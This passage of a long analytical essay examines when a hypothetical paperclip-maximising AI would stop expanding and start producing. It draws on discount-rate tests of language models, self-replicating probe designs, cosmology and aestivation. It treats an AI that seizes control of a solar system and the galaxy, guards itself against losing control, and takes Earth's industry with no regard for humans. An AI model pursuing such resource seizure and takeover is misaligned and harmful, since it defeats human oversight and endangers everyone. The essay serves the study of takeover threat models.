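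*EconEvals* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 16 models, which chose between \$100 immediately and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. A single interest rate described most models' choices well. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.8, and newer models tended to score higher. But the models had instructions to choose on behalf of a user. When the instructions also specified an interest rate, nearly all the models applied it correctly at least 90% of the time. These models may therefore have no fixed rate of their own.

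Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard 27-question test of human impatience. The test assumes hyperbolic discounting at a rate $k$, with delays measured in days. A smaller $k$ means more patience.

| Who took the test | $k$ | Days until a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 |
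| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Human control group | 0.013 | 77 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 |

The models looked several times more patient than people, but the two Qwen models chose erratically when the researchers varied the later amount to find the point where each switched its choice. The median discount rate $k$ for Qwen3-4B rose to 0.018, above the human figure. When it reasoned in writing first, it turned down \$620 in a week for \$31 today. Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin patient, chose to wait 117 days for the same \$54 available immediately, with the stated reason that waiting might help with impulse control.

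Larger models did better in a separate test of 30 models. Each chose between \$20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 chose it at least 95% of the time, while a small Qwen model mostly picked whichever option was listed first. Even GPT-5.4 was less consistent over long periods, and with a 50-year horizon it changed its answer in 27% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

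*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports less consistent choices. Models chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one, up to about \$85, later. Most, including several that reason before answering, didn't become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose and the delay shortened. How patient a model appears therefore depends partly on how researchers measure it.

The models may also be describing human preferences. In an exchange reproduced in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model wrote that the questions were a test of impatience, that it had no use for money, and that it had estimated an answer from how people usually discount. We can't be sure this is how it chose, since Rios-Sialer and colleagues found cases where a model's written reasoning favoured one option but its final answer was the other. But imitation would explain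 why models trained on human writing produce the hyperbolic curves that psychologists find in people.

Money is also a poor stand-in for a target because, as Steve Rayhawk pointed out, someone may want it early only to invest it.

The experiments are also far too coarse to measure the rates that matter here. *EconEvals* tested interest rates in steps of 0.1%, so it couldn't reliably distinguish a rate of 0.05% a year from one of 0.001%. In the Milky Way's disc, a maximiser with the higher rate would stop expanding after about 4,000 years, while one with the lower rate would continue to the edge of the galaxy.

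## Does it have to choose between expanding and producing?

A maximiser might make paperclips at home while its probes fly to other stars. The stopping dates worked out so far are based on the assumption that it can't expand and produce at the same time. Whether it has to choose depends on how much of its resources expansion uses.

Expanding may take almost none of the resources a maximiser could use for producing. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) planned how humans could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to show that the absence of visible aliens is even more puzzling than it seems, because aliens from other galaxies could have reached us too. The plan needs technology that doesn't exist yet but breaks no known law of physics. They assumed that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task people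 can perform. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a machine that has already taken over a solar system.

### Six hours of sunlight

The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up the planet and turn the material into sunlight collectors, which go into orbit around the Sun and beam back energy for more digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material off the planet, and that half of the material is suitable for collectors. Each batch takes five years to process and put into position.

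Each batch helps to build the next, so the work keeps speeding up. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of it disappears in the last four years. With five years allowed for the last batch, the result is a complete Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures most of the Sun's light, after about 36 years. By then the collecting area has grown from one square kilometre to about $4\times10^{16}$, doubling about every eight months.

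The swarm then powers the launch of the probes. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, the part that makes copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this figure by comparison with nature, where a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. The whole probe is much heavier because it must carry a rocket to slow down on arrival. Fixed launchers at home, such as long electromagnetic guns, can accelerate the probe, so it needs no rocket for departure.

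| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Rocket for slowing down | Mass of each probe | Probes per galaxy | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 2 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 2 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | matter and antimatter | 5 kg | 40 | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the paper's title is the time needed to launch fusion probes if the whole swarm powers the launchers. The probes fly to their galaxies without stopping at stars on the way. On arrival, each replicator builds a new swarm and sends probes to the stars around it, so two or three generations can reach nearly every star.

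### The weakest parts of the design

Armstrong and Sandberg consider the rockets and the dust between galaxies the most vulnerable parts of their plan. A rocket has to slow down its remaining fuel as well as the replicator, so a small loss of efficiency adds a lot of mass. They assume a fission rocket could use 90% of the energy the reaction releases. With 50%, which is closer to what they report for current reactor designs, the rocket equation gives a launch mass of about 3,500 tonnes instead of 31 (which they round up to 35). Even at 90% efficiency, a fission rocket would need a mass of fuel greater than Jupiter's to stop from 99% of light speed.

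At these speeds, a speck of dust hits with the energy of a bomb. The plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy at 99% of light speed because, on the longest trips, only about one in 31 would get through. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that ten times as much large dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda. But their own formula gives better odds. With that much dust, a probe sent ten million light-years would still have a 97% chance of arriving, though the farthest galaxies would need about $7\times10^{14}$ probes each.

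But the formula assumes that a probe can fold itself into a shape with a cross-section of one square centimetre, which is hard to believe for the heavier probes. A 35-tonne bar of uranium that thin would be 18 km long. A probe with a cross-section of one square metre would meet 10,000 times as much dust and would need good shielding, which the plan doesn't include.

The 30-gram replicator is at least as speculative. A more cautious design from 1980 weighed 500 tonnes and took 500 years to copy itself. With a replicator that heavy, the launches would use the swarm's entire output for 900 to 11,400 years, depending on the speed. Reaching everything would then be a major undertaking for a single solar system, but each galaxy would still take at most about eight minutes of output.

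### How cheap probes change the stopping rule

Suppose the maximiser puts a share $c$ of its home resources into probes and the rest into paperclips. The probes arrive after $s$ years and multiply its total resources by $m$. The gain is then $m-1$ times its home resources, and discounting at a rate $d$ reduces the value of this gain to $(m-1)e^{-ds}$. The launch is worthwhile if this is more than $c$, or

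$$d<\frac{\ln\left((m-1)/c\right)}{s}.$$

The ratio $(m-1)/c$ is the destination's value divided by the resources the probes require. This agent keeps producing at home during the flight, unlike an agent that must wait, which needs $d$ to be below $\ln m/s$.

Take the 2.5-million-light-year trip to Andromeda again, which would double the maximiser's resources. Launching two fusion probes takes about 28 microseconds of one swarm's output. For a maximiser with 100 billion swarms, this is about $10^{-23}$ of a single year's output, so $c=10^{-20}$ is a generous allowance. At close to light speed, the trip is then worthwhile at any discount rate below

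$$\frac{\ln\left(10^{20}\right)}{2{,}500{,}000}\approx0.0018\%\text{ a year}.$$

That is about 66 times the limit for an agent that must wait.

Because of the logarithm, the design's weak points have surprisingly little effect on the result, as long as the probes can reach their destination. Replacing the 30-gram replicator with the 500-tonne one means a fusion probe takes about 17 million times the resources, but lowers the limit only from 0.0018% to 0.0012%. Speed matters much more. Halving the probe's speed halves the limit, and a maximiser right at the limit would accept using 58% more resources to arrive 1% sooner.

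The table compares the distances at which expansion stops. The middle column repeats the earlier results for a maximiser that must wait and expands at close to light speed. The last column is for a maximiser that sends two fusion probes to each destination at 80% of light speed and takes 36 years to build a swarm on arrival.

| Discount rate per year | If it must wait | If it can produce at home meanwhile |
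|---|---|---|
| 50% | the home solar system | about 17 light-years away |
| 1% | about 300 light-years away | about 2,600 light-years away |
| 0.01% | about 20,000 light-years away | past the edge of the galaxy |
| 0.001% | the edge of the galaxy | about 3.7 million light-years away, past Andromeda |
| 0.00001% | somewhere beyond Andromeda | about 370 million light-years away |

Even a very impatient maximiser would therefore send probes to nearby stars, since they would use almost none of its resources. Dust is thicker inside a galaxy than between galaxies, so probes might have to fly more slowly there, which would shorten these distances in proportion.

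### When is the choice real?

While it is building the first swarm, the maximiser does have to choose between expanding and producing. Growth at this stage is roughly exponential, $R'=rR$, because each collector helps to make more collectors, so making paperclips slows the growth. If the maximiser put a tenth of its output into paperclips throughout, the swarm would take about 40 years to build instead of 36. It would gain about five weeks' worth of the finished swarm's output, but delay everything the finished swarm could do by four years. With growth this fast, even a maximiser that discounts at 50% a year should finish the swarm before it makes any paperclips.

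Once the maximiser is spreading between the stars, the equation changes. For a sphere that expands at a fixed speed, $R=kt^3$ and

$$R'=3kt^2,$$

where $k$ depends on the speed and on how densely matter is spread. The right-hand side no longer contains $R$. Doubling the output of a star deep inside the territory does nothing to speed up a frontier that is already moving as fast as it can. The stars in the interior can therefore make paperclips while the frontier goes on advancing, and only the small share that builds and launches probes is unavailable for production.

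Overlapping the two raises the total value considerably. If factories run in every region from the moment the maximiser settles it, the discounted value of everything they make is proportional to

$$\int_0^\infty kt^3e^{-dt}\,dt=\frac{6k}{d^4}.$$

If a maximiser had to stop expanding before it could produce, its best plan would be to expand until year $3/d$ and then run its factories for ever, which is worth about $1.34k/d^4$. Producing while it expands is worth about 4.5 times as much, whatever the discount rate $d$.

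Producing at home while expanding also removes most of the risk that the maximiser loses control before making any paperclips. If the chance of losing control is 1% a year, a maximiser that must wait has only a 5% chance of lasting until production starts, but one that starts when its first swarm is finished has a 70% chance of making some paperclips. The maximiser also has no reason to stop expanding later, because home production continues either way.

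Expansion ends when the maximiser has sent probes to everything it can reach and the last of them has arrived. It then no longer has to choose between expanding and producing, although it might still have reasons to put off production, such as waiting for a colder universe. If probes need few resources, it has one less reason to delay. But a maximiser that values later output as much as earlier output and considers itself safe still needs a reason to start early.

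### How far could it get?

The galaxies outside our group are moving away from us because the space between us and them is expanding. The expansion is accelerating, and in the standard model of cosmology it eventually doubles their distances from us every 12 billion years. A probe that leaves today therefore covers a smaller fraction of the remaining gaps each year.

Let $a(t)$ be the size of these gaps relative to their size now. The farthest galaxy that light leaving today can reach is at a present distance of

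$$D=\int_{\text{now}}^\infty\frac{\text{speed of light}}{a(t)}\,dt.$$

If $a$ doubled every 12 billion years from now on, the integral would be about 17.3 billion light-years. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) uses the full history of the expansion and gets 16.5 billion. A sphere of this radius contains about 20 billion galaxies. Ord's count is higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's partly because they counted only bright galaxies. At lower speeds, the radius shrinks in proportion.

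Much of the matter inside the sphere may be useless to a maximiser, because about 98% is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread thinly between the galaxies. If everything has to end up in one place, perhaps because the target is a single computation, the maximiser can bring back matter or results from at most half the sphere's radius, a region with about 2 billion galaxies.

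Even a perfectly patient maximiser would stop growing at this boundary. Travelling at light speed, it would reach half of the available galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. If it couldn't produce while expanding and didn't discount the future, it might wait tens of billions of years for the last 1%. Reaching that 1% wouldn't delay production if probes took few resources to send.

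### What does a delay in launching cost?

Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, which Ord points out is only about one part in 5 billion of the total. A delay of a million years loses about 0.02% of the galaxies, a billion years about 20%, and ten billion years about 80%. After about 150 billion years, nothing outside the Local Group is reachable.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if it makes the probes faster. Sandberg (2018) calculates in *Space races* that on a journey of a billion light-years at close to light speed, a speed increase of about one billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. A maximiser whose technology was still improving would therefore have good reason to delay its long-distance launches, but it could make paperclips while it waited.

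Gathering nearby resources before a long trip can also get a group there sooner. In Sandberg's example, two groups race to a star 200 light-years away. One has 80% of a solar system's resources, leaves immediately at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The other could reach only 55% of light speed if it left immediately, but it first collects material from neighbouring stars to power a faster launch and arrives after as little as 214 years. Less than seven years of gathering isn't enough to win, and more than 40 gives the first group too long a head start.

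A lone maximiser could use the same method to extend its range. Cosmic expansion gradually slows a probe relative to the galaxies it passes. A probe launched once at half the speed of light would travel about 4 billion light-years. If it stopped every billion years to build a launcher and accelerate again, it would travel 7.5 billion light-years, and the number of galaxies within reach would rise from 116 million to about 750 million.

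### What if dark energy is fading?

The boundary exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating. Cosmologists call whatever drives the acceleration dark energy, and in the standard model its density never changes. In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. Schilling (2026) reports in *Dark energy could be fading* that the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is "very convinced" that the universe isn't expanding as expected, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong.

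The evidence has become somewhat weaker since then. When combined with observations of exploding stars and of the faint glow left over from the Big Bang, the 2025 data differed from the constant model by as much as 4.2 standard deviations. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that better measurements of the exploding stars have reduced the difference to between 3.2 and 3.4, well short of the 5 that physicists usually require for a discovery. They equate the lower figure to odds of about five to one in favour of changing dark energy, and give the verdict "Not Proven".

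Other results from 2026 haven't settled the matter. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) reports a new analysis that favours changing dark energy by 2.7 standard deviations. A catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars, described in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, also departs from the model in which dark energy is constant, but in a slightly different direction. These results don't mean that the acceleration has stopped, and Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported in June that it continues. Leroy and Escoffier (2026), in *Télescope spatial Euclid*, expect the first dark energy results from the European space telescope Euclid in mid-2027.

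If the fading model that Lahav and Shah describe is right, matter will dominate the universe again in about 6 billion years, and the expansion will keep slowing for ever. The distances between galaxies would then grow roughly as $t^{2/3}$. The integral for $D$ would grow without bound, so a maximiser could eventually reach any galaxy, however long it delayed setting out.

This would bring back Eugine_Nier's puzzle for a maximiser that had to wait before making paperclips. The distance it could cover, measured in today's distances, would grow as $t^{1/3}$. Its matter would grow as the cube of that distance, and so in proportion to time, which is a fractional growth rate of $1/t$ a year. With a yearly discount rate $d$, it would stop expanding after about $1/d$ years, when its growth rate had fallen to $d$. Without a discount rate, it would never stop. A maximiser whose probes used few resources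 could also expand for ever, but it could make paperclips the whole time.

Ord doubts that an endless region would provide endless resources. Most matter may decay before anyone reaches it, and in a large enough universe other civilisations would eventually block the way in every direction. Fading dark energy could also, in principle, let gravity pull everything back together, which would give the maximiser a deadline. Lahav and Shah find that the data don't favour the models in which this happens.

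### Could competition make expansion expensive?

All of this assumes that the maximiser needs few resources to keep its frontier expanding, but competition could change that. In Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), colonies around stars send out seeds to start new colonies farther away, and nobody can enforce ownership of the unclaimed stars. The colonies with the highest average speed stay near the leading edge. A colony that pauses to make paperclips falls behind, and others take the stars it would have reached. Hanson's *The Great Filter* adds that competing colonists may send faster and riskier probes on longer and longer journeys to reach new territory first.

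When Hanson announced the paper on a mailing list, the subscriber Wei Dai asked whether this pressure would apply only at the borders and leave the interior almost untouched. Hanson doubted the interior would stay that way for long, but said one would need a model to find out.

A lot depends on whether the race to expand uses up time or matter. Suppose every newly settled galaxy spends its first million years only launching probes, and the frontier moves at close to light speed. When the territory is a billion light-years in radius, only about 0.3% of its galaxies are still in this phase, and the rest can produce. But every galaxy in the interior was once at the frontier, so if the colonists burn most of each galaxy's matter to win the race, as Hanson's title suggests, only the remainder is available for production.

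Under the cheap-probe rule, if doubling the maximiser's resources used up half of what it already had, $c$ would be 0.5 and the limit on $d$ would be $\ln 2/s$, the same as for an agent that must wait. If doubling used up everything it had, the trip wouldn't be worthwhile even without discounting.

Sandberg finds that racing rarely requires using resources on that scale. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can go, and more energy doesn't help beyond that limit. Even absurdly fast probes would need only the resources within a sphere whose radius is 464 times that of the sphere needed to launch probes at 87% of light speed. That radius is small compared with the distances the probes could cover. The main exception is a race in which both sides have already reached the maximum speed. Each side might then launch as many probes as it could, because each probe would add a chance of winning,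 and this could consume any amount of resources.

A maximiser that controls its region has no rivals there, so it can avoid this kind of race unless its own colonies start competing. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, accepts that behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly the colonists coordinate. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that the earlier paper assumes short hops between neighbouring stars, so selection acts over many generations. If probes fly directly to their destinations, there may be only two generations between the first solar system and the last. Their reply requires long flights to be possible, so more dust than they expect would also make Hanson's picture more likely. In either case, an alien civilisation expanding towards the maximiser could start a race.

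### Would it ever finish improving itself?

The maximiser could also put off production to keep improving its technology, and that research might have no natural end. Kaarel Hänni argues in *thinking (ever better) will continue* that it would be "profoundly weird" for history to consist of a period of thinking and self-improvement followed by a period of doing things, such as filling the universe with copies of some structure. On Hänni's view, the question of how to think better is endless, so there will always be interesting problems left. Hänni also expects thinking to make up most of what advanced minds do and enjoy, so they would have no separate activity to move on to.

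Hänni's claim is about how minds naturally develop, and it allows for exceptions, such as simple self-copying machines that consume one planet after another. Hänni also thinks that fast growth in energy use and computing could give way to a long era of slower growth, and that something similar might happen to intelligence. Hänni acknowledges that a careful economic analysis of how a mind should divide its effort between thinking and doing is still missing.

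The argument fits a curious mind better than a paperclip maximiser, which has no interest in a problem unless solving it leads to more paperclips. Even if there is no end to what the maximiser could learn, learning can gain it only a limited number of paperclips. If its factories already turn 99% of their metal into paperclips of the smallest size that counts, further research into manufacturing can add only about 1% to the output from each tonne.

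Research also needn't delay production much, because every factory in the galaxy can use the same discovery. But some production is hard to undo. If a better method would get 1% more paperclips from the same metal, the maximiser couldn't apply it to metal it had already made into paperclips without using a lot of resources to recycle it. A patient maximiser might therefore hold back most of its matter until its methods had nearly stopped improving, even if it had the resources to run its laboratories and factories at the same time.

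## Once it holds all it can reach, would it produce at once or wait?

A maximiser that has run out of things to take over might still gain by waiting, because the universe is cooling and some work takes less energy at lower temperatures. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should gather its resources early, then lie dormant for hundreds of billions of years before using them. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. A maximiser could postpone production for the same reason, long after it had stopped expanding.

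### Why wait for the cold?

Computers constantly erase information, for instance when they correct errors or clear memory for reuse. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit, a single 0 or 1, releases heat of at least

$$E=kT\ln 2,$$

where $T$ is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At half the temperature, the same store of energy can erase twice as many bits. Engineers can design computations that run backwards and so avoid most erasures, but even those computers have to clear out errors eventually.

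The coldest thing widely available is the radiation left over from the Big Bang, now about 2.7 K above absolute zero. It cools as the universe expands. In the standard model its temperature will eventually halve every 12 billion years, so a joule saved for that long can power twice as much computation.

The cooling can't go on for ever, because accelerating expansion surrounds every observer with a horizon that gives off faint radiation at a constant $2.7\times10^{-30}$ K. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the background will cool to this level in about 1.4 trillion years. Each joule could then erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits as it can now, and the mass of the Earth could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. Waiting any longer would gain nothing, so they conclude that the civilisation they model would not postpone its computation indefinitely.

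The wait might reasonably end much sooner. At about $10^{-8}$ K, which they expect in 270 billion years, stored bits start to flip mainly because of quantum effects, and further cooling no longer prevents errors. The gain by then is a factor of about 270 million. (The two dates imply slightly different rates of cooling. If the temperature halves every 12 billion years throughout, they become about 1.2 trillion and 340 billion years.)

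A working computer also heats itself. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that fills a supercluster of galaxies and must use up its matter within $10^{33}$ years, before protons decay. Even at that slow pace, its waste heat would keep it at about 7.6 millionths of a degree above absolute zero. Waiting would then multiply its computation by about 360,000 instead of $10^{30}$, and most of that gain would come within about 220 billion years.

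### How patient and how safe would it have to be?

Until the temperature reaches its floor, stored energy becomes more useful at a nearly constant rate of

$$\frac{\ln(10^{30})}{1.4\times10^{12}\text{ years}}\approx5\times10^{-11}\text{ a year},$$

or about 5 in 100 billion. This takes the place of the growth rate in the switching rule. An agent with a higher discount rate should start computing immediately, and one with a lower rate should wait until the gains stop. An earlier floor hardly changes the threshold, because it shortens the wait as well as reducing the gain. With the 270-billion-year limit, for example, it is about 7 in 100 billion.

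At a discount rate of 5 in 100 billion per year, a computation loses half its value if delayed by 14 billion years, roughly the present age of the universe. A maximiser could have a discount rate almost a million times higher and still fill the galaxy before producing anything. So an agent patient enough to finish expanding might still be far too impatient to aestivate, unless it discounts by experienced time and can sleep through the wait.

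The risk of losing control has the same effect as discounting. An agent that doesn't discount should wait only if it expects to lose control less than once in 20 billion years. If its chance of losing control were one in 10 billion each year, it would have about a $10^{-61}$ chance of keeping control for 1.4 trillion years, far too small for a $10^{30}$-fold gain to make up for.

Sandberg and colleagues reply that an agent can keep the risk down with backup copies. Suppose each copy has a one in ten chance of being destroyed in any century, independently of the others, and the survivors replace the lost ones. With $n$ copies, the chance of losing them all in one century is $10^{-n}$. If the agent starts with three copies and adds two whenever the number of centuries gains a digit, its total risk of losing every copy over all future time is only 1%. It would need 23 copies after 1.4 trillion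 years. But this calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so backups give no protection against a flaw they all share, or against goal drift that spreads from one to the rest.

### Does the heat have to go into the sky?

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) object that the aestivation argument assumes a computer can put its waste heat only into the background radiation. They think the scarce resource is negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy, or disorder, falls short of its maximum. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory at any temperature.

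Take two tanks of gas, one hot and one cold. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine, and the engine can clear a computer's memory by moving the disorder into the cold tank. The energy stays in the tanks. This works until both reach the same temperature, by which time the engine has erased at most

$$\frac{S_{\max}-S}{k\ln2}$$

bits, where $S$ is the tanks' total entropy at the start and $S_{\max}$ is their total entropy at the end. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by waiting for it to fall. Today's universe is full of hot stars and cold dust that could play the part of the tanks.

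A reason to wait appears only once the agent controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference within it. What remains is the difference between that lukewarm matter and the colder sky. If the matter has heat capacity $C$ and temperature $T_R$, and the sky is at temperature $T$, the agent can erase

$$N=\frac{C}{k\ln2}\left(\frac{T_R}{T}-1-\ln\frac{T_R}{T}\right)$$

bits. With matter at 27 K, waiting for the sky to cool from 2.7 K to 0.027 K makes $N$ about 148 times as large. An agent that kept drawing on the difference as the sky cooled would miss this gain, because its matter would cool along with the sky and each small drop in temperature would yield almost nothing.

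The reply therefore removes the case for waiting before starting production. A maximiser of computation that has just finished expanding still has stars and planets full of negentropy, and it can start using them without giving up any later gain. It might still go dormant once it has exhausted them. Since $N$ grows roughly as $1/T$, most of its lifetime's computation could come after that pause.

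Bennett and colleagues aren't sure that the later pause would be worthwhile either. Their agent could enclose part of the background radiation in boxes and use it as another tank, as long as it had spare matter to build them. In the far future, heat would also escape into the sky more and more slowly, and no insulation is perfect. They add that their simple model ignores the limited number of ways radiation in a finite volume can store energy, and that this might undermine both sides' conclusions.

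Their argument also assumes that the agent can prevent uncontrolled leaks of heat. Stars currently leak enormous amounts of it, so a maximiser has a further reason to take control of them quickly rather than leave them burning while it waits.

A maximiser could get some of the benefit of cold without waiting. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, takes no side on aestivation but points out that a computer far from its star can already run cold. At 550 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, the temperature is about 12 K, and a computer at 10 K can erase thirty times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. But getting rid of one watt of heat takes about 425 square metres of radiator at 12 K, compared with about a thousandth of a square metre at room temperature. A maximiser would therefore build small, hot computers near its stars if it were in a hurry, and vast, cold ones farther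 out if it were patient.

### What if the universe stops cooling, or never stops?

All the waiting dates depend on dark energy staying constant. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) describes a model in which it changes. In the model's best fit, the universe grows to 1.69 times its present size in about 11 billion years, then collapses completely about 20 billion years from now. The background radiation would cool only to about 1.6 K before warming again, so waiting could increase computation by at most 69%.

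That forecast relies on a particular model, and the data allow a wide range of values for it. Schilling calls such a collapse a remote possibility, although Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard model.

*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) also considers a case in which dark energy instead fades towards zero without a collapse. The background temperature would then have no floor and would fall in proportion to $t^{-2/3}$, where $t$ is the age of the universe, so any gain from waiting would grow as $t^{2/3}$. An agent with an annual discount rate $d$ would wait until the universe was $2/(3d)$ years old, or about 670 billion years for a rate of one in a trillion. Cooling alone would never give an agent that didn't discount a reason to stop waiting, but Sandberg and colleagues expect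 its own heat or the decay of matter to end the wait eventually.

### Targets that don't benefit from cold

A paperclip maximiser would probably run out of metal long before energy. Melting a gram of iron takes roughly 1,000 joules. If the maximiser could fuse hydrogen all the way into iron, as heavy stars do, making that gram would release about 800 billion joules. Bennett and colleagues note that their argument covers any activity that uses negentropy, including moving matter into chosen shapes, but reducing the energy needed doesn't help an agent that already has more energy than it can use.

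Meanwhile, its raw material would slowly disappear. Burning uses up little of it, since a typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into energy over its lifetime. Black holes take more, about 2.5% of the matter that goes into stars, and matter that has fallen in can't be made into paperclips. Galaxies also lose gas in winds and collisions, and after about $10^{19}$ years most of their stars will have drifted away or fallen into the central black hole.

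A maximiser that held the galaxy could reduce some of these losses without starting production. Sandberg and colleagues suggest seeding gas clouds with dust so that they break up into smaller stars, which don't collapse into black holes. This would take about three Earth masses of dust a year for a galaxy like ours.

Stars also make heavier elements, which could eventually amount to 20% of ordinary matter, compared with about 2% now. A maximiser that couldn't fuse elements itself might therefore wait for the stars to do it, although much of the new material wouldn't be metal. One that could fuse them wouldn't have this reason to wait. If it counts every paperclip ever made, even a small yearly loss of matter or chance of losing control is enough to make it start production as soon as it has nothing more to gain from expanding.

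If the maximiser counts paperclip-years, it should start early even when nothing threatens its matter, although waiting loses little of the total when the future is long. If matter lasts $10^{34}$ years, waiting 1.4 trillion years loses about one part in $10^{22}$. If the universe collapses in 20 billion years, waiting one billion years loses 5%.

Computers can serve many targets besides computation itself. A maximiser of happy simulated minds, for example, would face the same choice between producing at once and waiting as one that wanted calculations. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that value would no longer depend on cold if an agent could turn energy into something valuable without computing.

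### When would it dismantle its own machines?

The maximiser's probes, factories and computers are made of matter that could become paperclips. In the browser game *Universal Paperclips*, a player who has used up the rest of the universe can finish by dismantling the probes, the factories and finally the computer's own memory to make the last paperclips.

In a science-fiction story about the same situation, the probes do this in pairs. Whenever two meet and no other matter is left, one turns the other into paperclips. If every probe finds a partner in each round, their number halves each time, so $10^{20}$ probes would be down to one after 67 rounds. Distance would make a galaxy-wide version very slow, and the maximiser might prefer to leave one machine in every planetary system. This would leave very little matter unused, since a 500-tonne machine has about $10^{-18}$ of the mass of a planet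 like Mercury.

Guards are a harder problem, because dismantling them too early puts the remaining raw material at risk. Let the guards have mass $m$ and the unused material mass $U$. With the guards in place, the chance of losing control before production is finished is $q_1$, and without them it is $q_2$. Assume that finished paperclips survive a loss of control. Keeping the guards until the end yields an expected $(1-q_1)(U+m)$, while converting them now yields $m+(1-q_2)U$. It should keep them as long as

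$$(q_2-q_1)\,U>q_1\,m.$$

If guards cut the risk from 2% to 1%, for instance, the maximiser should keep them as long as there is more unused material than guard material, then convert them. The same rule applies to repair machines that keep the factories running. If the guards make production completely safe, the maximiser loses nothing by converting them last.

This rule doesn't fit a maximiser that counts paperclip-years, because its paperclips need protection after production ends. In the story, some probes spend their lives herding clouds of paperclips so that gravity doesn't pull them together into planets and stars. If the maximiser keeps a share $g$ of its matter for this kind of work, only $1-g$ can become paperclips. If doubling the share also doubles how long each paperclip lasts, the total is proportional to

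$$g(1-g),$$

which is highest when $g$ is one half. Half of everything it controlled would then never become paperclips. The best share would be smaller if paperclips lasted well without help, or if the universe was going to end before many of them were lost.

### Could checking use up everything?

Some of the machinery might also be for counting. Bostrom argues that a machine with a limited goal would keep checking its work. This is part of a wider problem he calls infrastructure profusion, in which an AI with an apparently simple goal builds a disproportionately large infrastructure to serve it, as the philosopher John Danaher explains in a summary for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI that wants to maximise its own reward signal. Even if it gave later reward less weight, it could fix the signal at its highest level and then take control of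 all available resources in pursuit of that goal.

Bostrom also doesn't think it would be enough to let the machine stop once it was 95% sure of success, because it might reach that confidence by a method its designers would never have considered. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group discussion of the chapter, proposed limiting the energy the machine could use or the matter it could move. Such a limit would restrict checking as well as production, but the machine would have to count everything done by machines it built against the limit, which is hard to specify.

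Endless checking also requires the machine to represent ever smaller chances of error. If each recount reduces the chance of error tenfold, there is always a little more certainty to gain. But a machine that stored its confidence as an ordinary 64-bit number would round it to exactly 1 after about 17 recounts, and further recounts would then register no improvement. This limit would be an accident of the machine's design, and one that stored the chance of error instead could continue for much longer.

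A maximiser with an unlimited goal has less reason to recount its paperclips. A machine that has apparently made its million paperclips has no better use for its remaining matter than recounting, but an unlimited maximiser could turn that matter into more paperclips. It would have reason to build a counting machine only if the count were likely to lead to extra paperclips, perhaps by revealing a faulty factory or a seam of metal that its probes had missed, and it would eventually turn the counting machine into paperclips too.

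## Does a delay in production protect humans living nearby?

Even if production is centuries away, the delay probably wouldn't protect people living nearby. A maximiser that is still expanding doesn't yet need to turn cars, bridges and people into paperclips, but it does need power and somewhere to build, and at the start both are likely to come from Earth.

### Heat from industry on Earth

An AI that had just taken over would begin with the mines, factories and power stations that already exist. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy run entirely by robots could grow. With the production methods of 2017, its output could double about once a year, or closer to once every two years without fossil fuels. Growth could be much faster with better methods. In *The AI industrial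 explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder designs solar panels to last one year instead of 25, and finds that a power system made of them could double every ten days to a month.

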